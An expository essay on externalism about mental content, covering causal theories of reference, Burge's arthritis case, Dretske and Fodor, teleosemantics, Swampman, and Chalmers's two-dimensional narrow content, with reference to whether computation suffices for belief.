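What a speaker's words refer to can also depend on people who died long before he was born. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970, Saul Kripke observed that many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. That description fits many others, but these people still refer to Feynman when they use his name. On Kripke's account, someone names a baby, other people pick up the name from those present, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. A person at the far end of this chain refers to Feynman even if he cannot remember where he heard the name. Putnam regards this as a special case of people cooperating socially to fix what words refer to.

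Kripke adds that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he learned it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to his pet aardvark, he starts a new chain. But Kripke did not think these conditions were sufficient for reference. A chain may link "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, yet children who use the name are probably not talking about that saint.

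Gareth Evans showed in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) that a chain can fail even when everyone has the right intention. On the account he cites, "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo applied it to the island after misunderstanding a report from sailors. Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and later speakers meant to use it as he did, but it now refers to the island.

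Evans concluded that a name's reference depends on the main source of the information speakers associate with it. The information people associated with "Madagascar" eventually came mostly from the island, so the name came to refer to the island. Kripke later replied that the widespread present intention to refer to the island overrides the earlier intention to preserve the name's reference. On either account, two people who are exactly alike inside could refer to different things, because their names or their information could have come from different places.

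### Whether the patient has the concept of arthritis

A simple objection to Burge is that the patient's only mistake is believing that the word "arthritis" names what is wrong with his thigh. He may well believe this, but that does not rule out his also having a false belief about arthritis. He went to the doctor because he was worried about his thigh, and the word mattered to him only as a way of saying what he feared.

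In McKinsey's subtler version, the patient lacks the concept of arthritis but can still refer to the disease as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'". The patient believes, *of* that disease, that he has it in his thigh. In the other community, the same description picks out a wider group of ailments. This would explain why Burge's reports of the two patients seem correct, but it would make the case like the apple case, in which a person applies the same content to different things.

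To support this, McKinsey imagines that Arthur tells his friend Oscar about the disease he has discovered, and Oscar says he bets he has it in his thigh. It seems right to say that Oscar believes he has arthritis in his thigh. But no word in their language means arthritis, so his belief cannot depend on the meaning of such a word.

Burge considered this reading and rejected it because "arthritis" in the report captures how the patient himself thinks of his condition. McKinsey replies that this is what is in dispute. He also argues that if the patient had the concept, he would believe that he had an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, which is absurd. This second argument is less convincing, because it assumes that anyone with the concept must be able to replace it with its definition, and the sofa case is meant to show that a competent person can doubt a definition.

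According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Bach thinks that the patient's odd inferences about "arthritis" are evidence that he has a notion other than that of arthritis. Frances sets out a related argument about Alf, a teenager who hears that his uncle Bob had arthritis but doesn't learn what arthritis is. Later, at medical school, Alf learns the definition but wrongly decides that the word is ambiguous, like "bank". He now says "Uncle Bob had arthritis", remembering his childhood, and "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis", thinking of the disease he has studied. He is confused but not irrational, so he seems to have two concepts. The one from medical school is the concept of arthritis, so the one from childhood must be a different concept. If Alf already had that different concept as a teenager, he had no beliefs about arthritis then, and neither did Burge's patient.

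Frances replies that this is a puzzle for every theory of concepts, because the same thing can happen with other words. In one of Kripke's examples, Peter has heard of Paderewski both as a pianist and as a politician, and thinks that two men share the name. It would be strange to conclude that one of his two sets of beliefs was never about Paderewski. An externalist could likewise say that Alf has two concepts, both true of arthritis and nothing else. That would be enough for the limiting argument, which does not require the patient and his doctor to think of arthritis in the same way.

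### Whether belief reports capture what matters in psychology

Brian Loar accepts Burge's reports of what the two patients believe but denies that such reports capture the content that matters for psychology. Suppose a man believes he has arthritis, then learns the French word "arthrite" without realising that it names the same disease, and comes to believe he has that too. We can report either belief by saying that he believes he has arthritis, but he thinks he has two illnesses and will reason accordingly. So the two beliefs differ psychologically in a way that the report does not express.

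*Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée* (1992) considers Loar's objection to Burge the most important. According to the paper, Loar holds that Burge's cases affect only everyday talk about attitudes, while the intrinsic nature of attitudes is a matter for cognitive psychology, which can remain internalist.

Loar's example shows that belief reports leave something out, but what they include also matters. When the doctor tells the patient that arthritis cannot occur in the thigh, the two seem to disagree about the same disease, and the patient learns something about it. If only their private ways of thinking counted, we would find it hard to say what they disagreed about. Loar also leaves the limiting argument intact for beliefs as people ordinarily report them. To defend computational sufficiency, he would need to show that the remaining psychological content is enough for a belief.

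### Whether the two patients share a concept

Internalists can also hold that the man has the same concept in both communities. Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, argues that the man has the same dispositions to behave in each and therefore the same contents. The shared concept, sometimes called "tharthritis", also applies to ailments outside the joints. Burge denies that the same dispositions guarantee the same contents, so an externalist will not grant that step.

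On Crane's view, the first patient was right about his thigh all along. Yet when the doctor corrects him, the patient gives up his belief and asks what else could be wrong, rather than saying that he has the disease he had in mind and merely used the wrong name for it. Crane could say that the patient is just deferring to the doctor about words, but Crane would then have to explain why the patient also changes his mind about his thigh. It is also unclear which other ailments "tharthritis" covers, since the patient may have no view about most of them except that his doctor would know.

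Åsa Wikforss defends the shared concept differently, arguing that experts can be wrong about a disease, so the two communities may have different theories about the same one. The second might even be our own future community, after doctors discover that arthritis can affect ligaments. Sawyer replies that this confuses what the people in the story can know with what is true in it. Burge stipulates that "arthritis" is correctly used only for joints in the first community and more widely in the second. Cases like that surely occur, even if other apparent differences in meaning turn out to be differences in theory.

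### What deference requires of the individual

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must contribute to content before a linguistic community can supply the rest. The conditions they propose matter for anything that learns words from others, including a language model.

- **Putnam:** A speaker must know enough of the stereotype to meet the community's standards, and must be related to the community and the world in such a way that the word has its usual extension. She does not need to be able to recognise the things it is true of.
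- **Kripke:** A speaker must get a name through a chain of earlier users and intend, when learning it, to keep its reference. She does not need to know anything that distinguishes its bearer from other people.
- **Evans:** The intention to follow others is not enough. The thing referred to must also be the main source of the information that speakers associate with the name.
- **Burge:** The patient is generally competent in the language, has many correct beliefs about arthritis, and takes responsibility for using the word as his community does. Burge sets no exact minimum for understanding. The sofa theorist need not accept what experts say, provided he can recognise sofas and is willing to test his theory.
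- **McKinsey:** Deference lets a person refer to what others mean by a word, but to have a belief that involves the concept itself, she must fully understand it.

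## How causes and history fix content: information, function and Swampman

Deference can pass a word's content from one speaker to another, but it cannot explain how anybody's thoughts got content in the first place. If Putnam's word "elm" is true of elms because botanists can recognise them, the botanists' own concept needs some other source of content. Twin Earth suggests that this source lies partly in a thinker's surroundings, but it leaves open what relation a thought must have to elms or water to be about them. A theory of what gives a word or state its content is called a *metasemantics*. The main externalist theories appeal to a state's causes or its history.

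Philosophers often test these theories using the example of a frog. When something small and dark moves nearby, the frog's visual system produces a signal, R, and the frog darts out its tongue. It usually catches a fly, but it would also snap at a pellet that someone flicked past. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if R represents a fly, but not if R merely represents something small, dark and moving.

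If a state simply represented whatever caused it, it could never be mistaken, because the cause of each apparent mistake would become part of its content. Once a pellet caused R, for example, R would represent that there is a fly or a pellet, and the frog would be right. Similarly, a woman who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse" would be thinking, correctly, that there is a horse or a cow. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

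The simple theory also doesn't determine whether R represents a near cause or a distant one. The fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern causes R. People, at least, plainly represent distant things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out, you would not try to sit on a chair across the room if you saw it only as a stream of light.

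### Information and learning

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from the way one thing can carry information about another, as tracks in the snow do about animals. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about s. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. The connection must also be lawful, so if two rooms both happen to be at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries no information about the other's temperature.

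Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is brown and 0.91 probable that it is a horse, but less than 0.9 probable that it is a brown horse. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not their combination. Second, information could get lost along a chain of signals even if every link met the threshold. Finally, someone who knows only that a ball was drawn from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones can't know that it is red, so it seems wrong to say that they have that information.

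Suppes's commentary, *Probability and information*, calls the requirement a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's project. The obvious worry is that hardly anything is certain. Dretske replies that we always calculate such probabilities relative to conditions we treat as fixed, for example, that the spring in a voltmeter won't suddenly go slack. He admits that the choice of these conditions is partly pragmatic.

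On this definition there is no false information, because nothing can carry the information that a fly is present unless one is. Beliefs can be false, so their content can't just be the information they carry at the moment. Dretske argues that beliefs get their content through learning. A child sees examples of birds and has her mistakes corrected until some structure in her head responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", her belief is false because the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds.

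The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out two objections from Fodor. The first is that learning has no clear end. The second is that if the child had seen the aeroplane just before her last lesson, it would have triggered the same structure, so we could equally say that she has learned to respond to birds or aeroplanes. The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach her about birds, because her thoughts would then get their content from the teacher's thoughts, and the theory was supposed to explain content without presupposing any.

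The frog presumably doesn't learn to produce R. Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and evolution can supply functions. He also raised a difficulty for this proposal. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can draw them upwards, where they die. If the function of the magnets is to indicate the sediment, they have misrepresented where it is, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have represented it correctly. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating the sediment *by* indicating the field, so both descriptions fit.

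For a time, Dretske held that a creature can determinately represent a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of near causes covers every way. A frog that could detect flies in only one way would therefore not determinately represent flies. This requirement seems too strict because it would also rule out innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

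### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution requires neither learning nor evolution. He thinks that cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, which we can express as two counterfactuals:

- If horses did not cause "horse" thoughts, cows would not cause them either.
- If cows did not cause "horse" thoughts, horses still would.

The second seems right because the woman could learn to tell cows from horses and still recognise horses. So the link from cows to the thought depends on the link from horses to the thought, but not the reverse. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*. On his theory, a state represents Xs if it is a law that Xs cause the state and every other actual cause depends asymmetrically on that law. The dependence must hold at a single time. Otherwise, the salivation of Pavlov's dogs would mean food, since the bell came to cause it only because food already did.

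The theory implies that the frog makes no mistake when a pellet causes R. If all flies turned white, they would stop causing R, but dark pellets would still cause it. So the link from pellets to R does not depend on the link from flies to R. Both depend on the link from small, dark, moving things to R, so R seems to represent such things.

Unfortunately, we can take the same reasoning a step further. Small, dark things cause R only by producing a certain pattern on the retina. If the pattern stopped causing R, the things would stop causing it too, but if the things began to look different, the pattern would still cause R. So by this reasoning, R represents the pattern rather than the things.

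People can detect most things in more than one way, for instance by sight and by sound, so no single pattern is basic in this way. But then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be no law on which all the others depend, in which case the theory would assign no content. *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa 1997) disputes Fodor's two reasons for thinking that his theory avoids treating near causes as content.

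Twin Earth also raises a difficulty for Fodor's theory. If H2O and XYZ are indistinguishable, neither could stop causing "water" thoughts unless the other stopped too, so the dependence is not asymmetric and the thoughts are about neither liquid in particular. Fodor once added a condition about a state's actual history, but he later dropped it, arguing that the laws of nature rule such twins out.

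It is also unclear why the dependence should hold. An electrode in the right place would presumably cause a "horse" thought whether or not horses did. When a cow causes the thought, the natural explanation for the dependence is that the thought means *horse* and the woman has mistaken the cow for a horse. But this explanation assumes the thought's meaning, which Fodor needs the dependence to explain.

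### What selection favoured

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories on which content depends on what a state, or the system that produces or uses it, was selected or trained to do. These theories usually define a thing's function by its past. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because selection favoured them for pumping blood. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and teleosemantics explains error in a similar way. Some theorists count individual learning, the spread of cultural practices or competition among neural connections as selection, in addition to evolution.

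In Ruth Millikan's version, a producer passes a representation to a consumer, whose job is to respond to it. In the frog, the visual system produces R and the prey-catching system consumes it. To find the content of R, Millikan asks what the consumer did that led selection to preserve it, and what R had to correspond to for this to work. Selection preserved prey-catching systems because they fed frogs, which they could do only when R coincided with food. R therefore represents that frog food is present, and the frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. R does not represent retinal patterns, because they do not feed frogs. R doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough for frogs to benefit.

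Karen Neander's version looks at the producer. The frog's visual system has no way of responding to whether something is nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. Selection favoured it for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, and that is what R represents. Neander excludes near causes with a second condition. In a simplified form, her account is that R represents C and not some nearer cause P if:

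1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means to responding to C, and not the reverse.

The visual system responds to the retinal pattern as a means of responding to the small, dark thing, not the other way round. Some critics doubt that the second condition fits Neander's basic idea. On her account, the frog that snaps at a pellet is not mistaken, but error is still possible. For example, frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

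Neander intends her account only for perception, and it could not cover every thought, since a thought about tomorrow is not caused by tomorrow. Within perception, her result seems better than Millikan's, because mainstream theories of vision hold that animals represent the surface features of things before anything deeper. Paul Pietroski devised another case against Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. On Millikan's theory, it represents that there are no snorf around, even if no living kimu could recognise one, and Millikan accepts this.

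The kimu also show how teleosemantics could make content wide even when two creatures' present surroundings are the same. Suppose a duplicate kimu lives on an identical hill, but its ancestors benefited from climbing because there was fruit at the top. On Millikan's theory, its state would represent fruit.

### Swampman

If history can change the content of a state, removing the history might remove the content. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. But according to Davidson, Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never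 met anyone, and he can't mean *house* by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson does not see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

Davidson bases this on a view about how thoughts connect to things. If all and only sightings of the moon cause someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means that the moon is there. People can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but Davidson holds that thought and language as a whole must rest on direct historical connections of this kind. Otherwise, he says, we could not find out what other people think. This last point doesn't clearly support him, because Swampman responds to the moon just as Davidson does and so would be exactly as easy to interpret. If thoughts must be open to interpretation, that seems to require the right dispositions rather than a particular history.

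Davidson says in a footnote that something created by accident or artificially could eventually think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history. Swampman's first thoughts would presumably be about whatever he dealt with first. Dretske's account of learning similarly implies that Swampman's states carry information from the start, as a petrol gauge does, but that none of them can be false until he has learned something.

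On Millikan's theory, it is less clear that Swampman would acquire contents over time. She had described a similar accidental duplicate in 1984, and said that it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears because its evolutionary history would be wrong. Learning can normally give a person new contents because selection shaped the mechanisms that do the learning, but no selection shaped Swampman's mechanisms.

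Fodor's conditions concern only the laws that hold at present. If they give Davidson's "horse" thoughts their content, they immediately give Swampman's the same content. Bence Nanay gets a similar result by defining a trait's function as what *would* contribute to fitness, regardless of its history. According to Artiga (2012), Jesse Prinz's theory of concepts is intended to combine Fodor's approach with Dretske's. It includes a condition about a concept's original cause, which Swampman's concepts do not meet.

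Swampman might also have some thoughts but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some contents may depend only on a thought's conceptual or computational role, in which case Swampman could have them immediately. The thought that something exists is a plausible example. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* considers Joe Levine's argument that Swampman might lack the concept of water but have the concept of a watery substance, and denies that the conclusion follows.

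### Those who accept the denial

Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, argues that the dispute is not just about how to use the word "thought". Humans resemble one another because their genes are copied from a common pool and selection keeps removing harmful changes. That is why psychologists can study a few people and learn about the rest. Swampman resembles humans only because he happens to resemble Davidson. Swamp people don't form a kind of their own either, since a series of tiny changes would lead from any one of them to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower. Millikan concludes that human psychology does not apply to Swampman. On her view, his organs have no functions, so he cannot use his brain correctly or incorrectly, and he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

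A defender of computational sufficiency could reply that cognitive science studies a kind of organisation, which Swampman has. Millikan's argument about dispositions is harder to answer. Suppose we say that Swampman's thoughts are about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to respond to her. He is equally disposed to respond to her lookalike in Australia, if she has one, and he would fail to respond to her in a good enough disguise. We therefore need to say which of these possible encounters count. If only those in normal conditions count, we need a standard of what is normal for the creature. Davidson's evolutionary history and the way he learned to recognise people can help supply that standard, but Swampman has no history of either kind. Fodor seems to face the same difficulty, because his counterfactuals also require a choice of which possibilities to consider. Millikan presents this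 as a challenge to her opponents, not a proof that they must fail.

Others try to explain why people find it so hard to believe that Swampman can't think. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye arises without selection, so we are used to inferring a function from the appearance of design. Neander thinks this habit misleads us about Swampman, whose design is only apparent. She and Millikan also draw on Kripke and Putnam's view of water. Water without H2O seemed possible before people knew what water was, but it never was possible. Similarly, Swampman may seem able to think only because we don't know what thinking is.

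David Papineau concedes more, allowing that Swampman might have intentional states. But he says this is irrelevant because teleosemantics concerns only what such states are in the actual world. This protects the theory but makes it harder to use against computational sufficiency, because if an accidental duplicate could think, history is not necessary for thought.

### Those who take Swampman as a refutation

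Many philosophers find it incredible that Swampman has no beliefs. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues sympathetic to naturalism, who gave this as their most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

An argument from conscious experience does not rely on this reaction. Many philosophers think that what a person experiences at a given moment depends only on what is going on inside her. If so, Swampman has experiences as soon as he exists. But if he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this is an intentional state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Dretske denies that experience depends only on what is inside, while Neander and Papineau allow experience without intentional states. Both replies have drawbacks, and someone who finds the connection between experience and content obvious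 will take them as further reasons to give up the theory.

One can also reject the story itself. Read and Allesøe (2019) argue in *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was* Davidson that the thought experiment gives too little weight to the fact that Swampman comes into being suddenly and in a different place. Millikan reports biologists' complaint that large molecules such as haemoglobin can't be made by throwing their parts together, because the parts won't stick. She suggests, half in jest, that a physicist could get Swampman by running Davidson's decomposition in reverse, but that Swampman would then live backwards.

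### The same computation without a mind

Chalmers restricts himself to the actual laws of nature, so it matters whether those laws permit Swampman. But the example only needs the same computation, as with the twins on Twin Earth, so a computer whose memory filled up with the right program by chance would do instead. This is extremely unlikely, but no law seems to forbid it.

If every intentional state requires a suitable history, a system without that history has no intentional states. This makes the limiting argument's conclusion much stronger. On Twin Earth, the same computation occurs with a different belief, but here it occurs without any beliefs, desires or intentions, so no internal computation is sufficient for any intentional state. The premise is also harder to defend, because someone can accept that Oscar's "water" thoughts depend on his surroundings without accepting that all thoughts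 depend on the past.

Even the stronger conclusion does not favour brains over computers, since Swampman has a human brain. How far it weakens the claim that computation is enough for beliefs depends on which kind of history is necessary. If Davidson is right, a computer that ran the right computation and interacted with the world for long enough could come to have thoughts, just as Swampman could. If Millikan is right, it would also need a history of selection. A computer that someone designed, or whose program was a copy of an earlier one, might have a suitable history even though Swampman does not, because its organisation would not be accidental.

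## What content might be fixed from inside

Swampman lacks Davidson's history, but he would reason and act just as Davidson would have. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth also reason and act alike. If the tap runs dry, both go looking for a stream, apparently for the same reason. Many philosophers who accept that Oscar's belief about water has wide content therefore think it also has narrow content, which his counterpart's belief shares. This matters for computational sufficiency because Chalmers claims that computation can supply a belief's narrow content, if there is such a thing.

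### What the twins seem to share

Wide content can be a poor guide to behaviour even when nobody has a twin. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers borrows David Kaplan's example of a man whose trousers catch fire while someone else watches. The man thinks "My trousers are on fire" and the onlooker thinks "His trousers are on fire". The two beliefs have the same wide content, since they are true in the same circumstances, but only the man jumps into a river. Conversely, two people who each think "I am hungry" have beliefs about different people, yet they behave alike. Fodor also gave a causal argument, that content can affect behaviour only through what is inside a person.

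Wide content also fits badly with judgments about who is rational. In Kripke's example, Pierre hears in France that "Londres" is pretty and believes it. Later he lives in London, finds it ugly, and never suspects that it is the same city. His two beliefs contradict each other in wide content, but he could not discover this just by thinking, so he does not seem irrational. Robert Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world as Pierre takes it to be, but he suspects that how Pierre takes the world to be also depends on causes and other people.

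Another argument concerns self-knowledge. If Oscar moved to Twin Earth and stayed for years, his word "water" would presumably come to mean the local liquid, and he would notice no change in his thoughts. So if people can always tell by introspection whether two of their thoughts have the same content, that content is not wide. Burge denies that they can always tell. He holds that Oscar knows what he is thinking at any given time, but that this does not let him compare it with what he thought years ago.

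The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* adds an argument from conscious experience, similar to the one about Swampman's sensation of red. Terence Horgan and John Tienson find it plausible that a duplicate of your brain would share your experiences if it received the same signals, and would therefore share some contents. But the shared contents might be only those of perception, unless beliefs also have a distinctive feel, which is more controversial.

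These arguments suggest what narrow content should explain, but not what it is. An obvious candidate is a description such as "the clear liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here", which picks out H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his counterpart. But "liquid" may have wide content too. On another Twin Earth, what people call "liquids" might be very fine sand. We could replace "liquid" with a further description, but the same problem could arise for the words in that description.

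### Conceptual role

In 1986, Ned Block proposed that the narrow content of a state is its *conceptual role*, the part it plays in the reasoning and decisions that lead from sensory input to behaviour. Suppose someone's thoughts contain a symbol, \*. When she believes P and believes Q, she tends to believe P\*Q, and when she believes P\*Q, she tends to believe P and to believe Q. The symbol seems to mean "and", whatever her surroundings are like.

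This proposal suits computational sufficiency well, since systems that run the same computation have states with the same conceptual roles.

It is much less clear that conceptual roles provide truth conditions. Oscar's inferences about water do not specify what the world must be like for "water is wet" to be true. Block himself regarded conceptual role as something that helps to determine content, and left open whether it is also a kind of content. Even for "and", the proposal may get the order of explanation backwards. Logicians usually give the meaning of "and" by saying when "P and Q" is true, and then check whether the rules of inference fit. Those rules also allow only correct inferences, whereas a person's actual inferences include mistakes.

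Conceptual roles also lead to *holism*, the view that each state's content depends on nearly all the others. Suppose Oscar learns that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains. He will draw new inferences about water, boiling and mountains, so the roles of all three concepts change, along with those of any concepts connected to them. Holism implies that he now means something different by "water", but we would normally say he has just learned something about water. Two people would also hardly ever share a content, since no two people have exactly the same beliefs.

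Holism does not prevent computation from fixing conceptual roles. But the resulting contents would be so specific that Oscar could not share them with his neighbours, even though a psychologist would want to explain their behaviour in the same way as his.

### A function from contexts to contents

Fodor (1987) proposed a narrow content that the twins share and that also explains why their wide contents differ. He took it to be a function from contexts to wide contents. If f is the narrow content of the belief that each twin expresses by saying "water is wet", then:

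f(Earth) = that H2O is wet
f(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

A context includes where someone acquired his concepts as well as where he is now, because a traveller to Twin Earth, like Burge's Adam, still thinks about H2O.

Fodor saw that this function has no truth conditions by itself. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ. When the twins think "Lake Superior is full of water", Oscar's thought is false and his counterpart's is true, although the two thoughts have the same narrow content. The function is also hard to put into words, since English sentences have wide contents. Fodor eventually gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

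Block pointed out that the function is not well defined until we know what must stay the same when we imagine a thought in another context. If only the mental symbol stays the same, the symbol will mean steel in some contexts. If what it refers to must stay the same, the function yields H2O everywhere, so the twins no longer share a function. Keeping the narrow content the same would give the right result, but the function was supposed to define narrow content.

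Whether computation fixes Fodor's function from context to content depends on which theory of wide content is true. If a state's content depends only on the system's causal organisation and its context, two systems that run the same computation share the function. But sharing it may not give both systems beliefs. On Millikan's theory, Davidson and Swampman could share the function, but Davidson's context gives him a belief about his house, while Swampman's gives him no content and therefore no beliefs.

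In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) refuses to discuss the matter in Fodor's terms. If someone on Twin Earth says "There is a glass of water on the table", Putnam translates it with the same English words, sometimes adding a footnote about XYZ. Whether he counts "water" as the same word depends on why he is translating, although he thinks a dictionary should treat the difference in extension as a difference in meaning. Following W. V. Quine, he considers it a mistake to think of contents as entities, whether mental or abstract. He thinks ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs and desires work well in context without them.

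If Putnam is right, the externalist has a problem too. Whether the twins believe the same thing would depend on the purpose of the comparison, but the limiting argument works only if the answer is the same for every purpose.

### Truth values across scenarios

Chalmers's two-dimensional account is meant to give narrow content its own truth conditions. It relies on two ways of considering a possibility. Suppose the twins know some chemistry but have not tested their liquid. Each can consider the possibility that his lakes contain XYZ *as actual*, and conclude that if they do, water is XYZ. Someone who knows that the lakes contain H2O can consider the same possibility *as counterfactual*. If Putnam and Kripke are right, she should say that if the lakes had contained XYZ, water would still have been H2O.

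The table applies this to the thought "water is H2O". Here, "Earth" and "Twin Earth" are two ways the thinker's own world could be, not two planets in one universe.

| World considered as actual | Truth value at Earth | Truth value at Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | True | True |
| Twin Earth | False | False |

Each row shows the thought's truth value at both worlds, on the assumption that one of them is actual. If the lakes actually contain H2O, "water" picks out H2O in every world, so the thought is true at both. If they actually contain XYZ, "water" picks out XYZ in every world, so the thought is false at both. The top row therefore gives the wide content of Oscar's thought, and the bottom row gives the wide content of his counterpart's.

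The narrow content is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is true if Earth is actual and false if Twin Earth is. The twins share it because each should accept "water is H2O" if he learns that his lakes contain H2O, and reject it if he learns that they contain XYZ.

Some worlds contain both planets, and a thinker in such a world needs to know which planet he is on before he can say what water is. Chalmers therefore uses *centred worlds*, which are worlds with a marked individual and time. David Lewis had already used them to describe what people believe. Chalmers's definition is roughly this:

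A centred world W verifies a thought T if and only if "if D, then S" is a priori, where D is a complete description of W and S is a sentence that expresses T.

A sentence is *a priori* if someone could know it without evidence from experience. D, the description of a centred world, may include "I" and "now", but not words like "water" that are open to Twin Earth cases. The narrow content of a thought is the pattern of its truth values across all centred worlds, or scenarios.

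Both twins should conclude that if the lakes actually contain XYZ and the pool contains H2O, the thought "There is water in my pool" is false. The account also covers Burge's patient, who uses "arthritis" for whatever others call by that name. His thought that arthritis can occur in the thigh is true in scenarios where the people around him use the word for a disease that can occur there, and false where they use it only for a disease of the joints. His duplicate's thought is true and false in the same scenarios. Chalmers says the thought is neither true nor false in scenarios where nobody uses the word.

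Chalmers's account resembles earlier ones by Kaplan and Stalnaker but gives different results. Kaplan assigned each expression a *character*, a function from contexts to contents. The character of "I", for example, picks out whoever is using it. But Kaplan's theory gives "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus, the same character, so it cannot explain why someone might be surprised to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Chalmers's account can, because in some scenarios the bright object in the evening sky is not the one in the morning sky.

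Stalnaker defines a sentence's *diagonal proposition* by evaluating the sentence in worlds where someone uses it, with whatever meaning it has there. In a world where "water is solid" means that snow is white, the sentence is true if snow is white there. Chalmers instead evaluates the thought that the person actually has, so nobody in the scenario needs to think it. For example, "someone is thinking" is false in a scenario where nobody thinks.

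On this account, narrow content has truth conditions, which the thinker's own scenario must meet for the thought to be true. A thought's narrow and wide contents always have the same truth value in the actual world. A brain in a vat would share its narrow contents with its duplicates, and presumably Swampman would too.

It is less certain that computation would be enough for narrow contents. Chalmers thinks that functional organisation and conscious experience together ultimately determine them. If his argument about switching between neurons and silicon works, a system with the right organisation also has the right experiences, and therefore the right narrow contents. But someone who rejects that argument could accept the rest of his account of narrow content and still deny that computation provides it. Chalmers also admits that nobody has yet explained such content in naturalistic terms.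 Explaining it by a person's dispositions to judge scenarios, the most obvious approach, is difficult because the account concerns how she *should* judge them with unlimited powers of reasoning.

### Objections to the two-dimensional account

Chalmers has a good answer to the charge of holism. When Oscar learns something new about water, he changes his mind about which scenario is actual. He does not usually change his view of what water would be if some other scenario were actual, so the content of his thoughts stays the same.

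Stalnaker has three doubts about narrow content. First, we may be unable to identify a belief apart from its content and then ask what content it would have had on Twin Earth. Second, diagonal propositions are defined only for worlds that contain the thought. Third, diagonal propositions are built out of wide contents, so they cannot explain wide content. Chalmers replies that his account doesn't require the thought to exist in other worlds, because it concerns only how a person's actual thought bears on a hypothesis about her own world. He also defines narrow content without mentioning wide content.

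This answers the three doubts but not Stalnaker's suspicion that the world as Pierre takes it to be already depends on his surroundings. Chalmers needs duplicates to consider exactly the same hypotheses, so D must avoid words like "water". Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames, Sarah Sawyer and others question whether a language without such words could describe a whole scenario. Chalmers says that phrases like "clear, drinkable liquid" are only a rough guide to a pattern that we can specify scenario by scenario. But his definition still uses complete descriptions, so he must assume that an ideal language could provide them.

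In *Bad Intensions*, a 2001 conference paper, Alex Byrne and Jim Pryor question whether competent speakers have the a priori knowledge that the account requires. Chalmers can point out that this knowledge need not take the form of a description. In Kripke's example, we suppose that the man called "Gödel" stole his famous proof from a man called Schmidt, and we judge that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief. Kripke used such judgments to show that names do not work like descriptions, and Chalmers treats them as evidence of how a name's reference depends on which scenario is actual. But Chalmers still has to show that these judgments are a priori. If they draw on what we have learned about how people use names, further learning could change them, and narrow content would again depend on what else a person believes.

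The account also gives all mathematical truths the same content, since they hold in every scenario. Chalmers accepts that mathematical beliefs need a finer kind of content. Many animals presumably have beliefs, but it is hard to see how a test based on a priori reasoning could apply to them.

### Perfectly symmetrical thinkers

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's book *Narrow Content* (2018) is the most sustained attack on the idea. In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) point out that it is trivial to assign contents to thoughts so that duplicates always match, since we could assign the content that 2 + 2 = 4 to every thought. The interesting question is whether any such assignment is useful, for example by giving each thought the right truth value.

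Possible worlds alone are not enough for this. If two duplicates in the same world both think "I am in room 250", one can be right and the other wrong, so truth must be relative to a person as well as a world. It must also be relative to a time, because Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats exactly, can have the same thought in two cycles and be right in only one of them.

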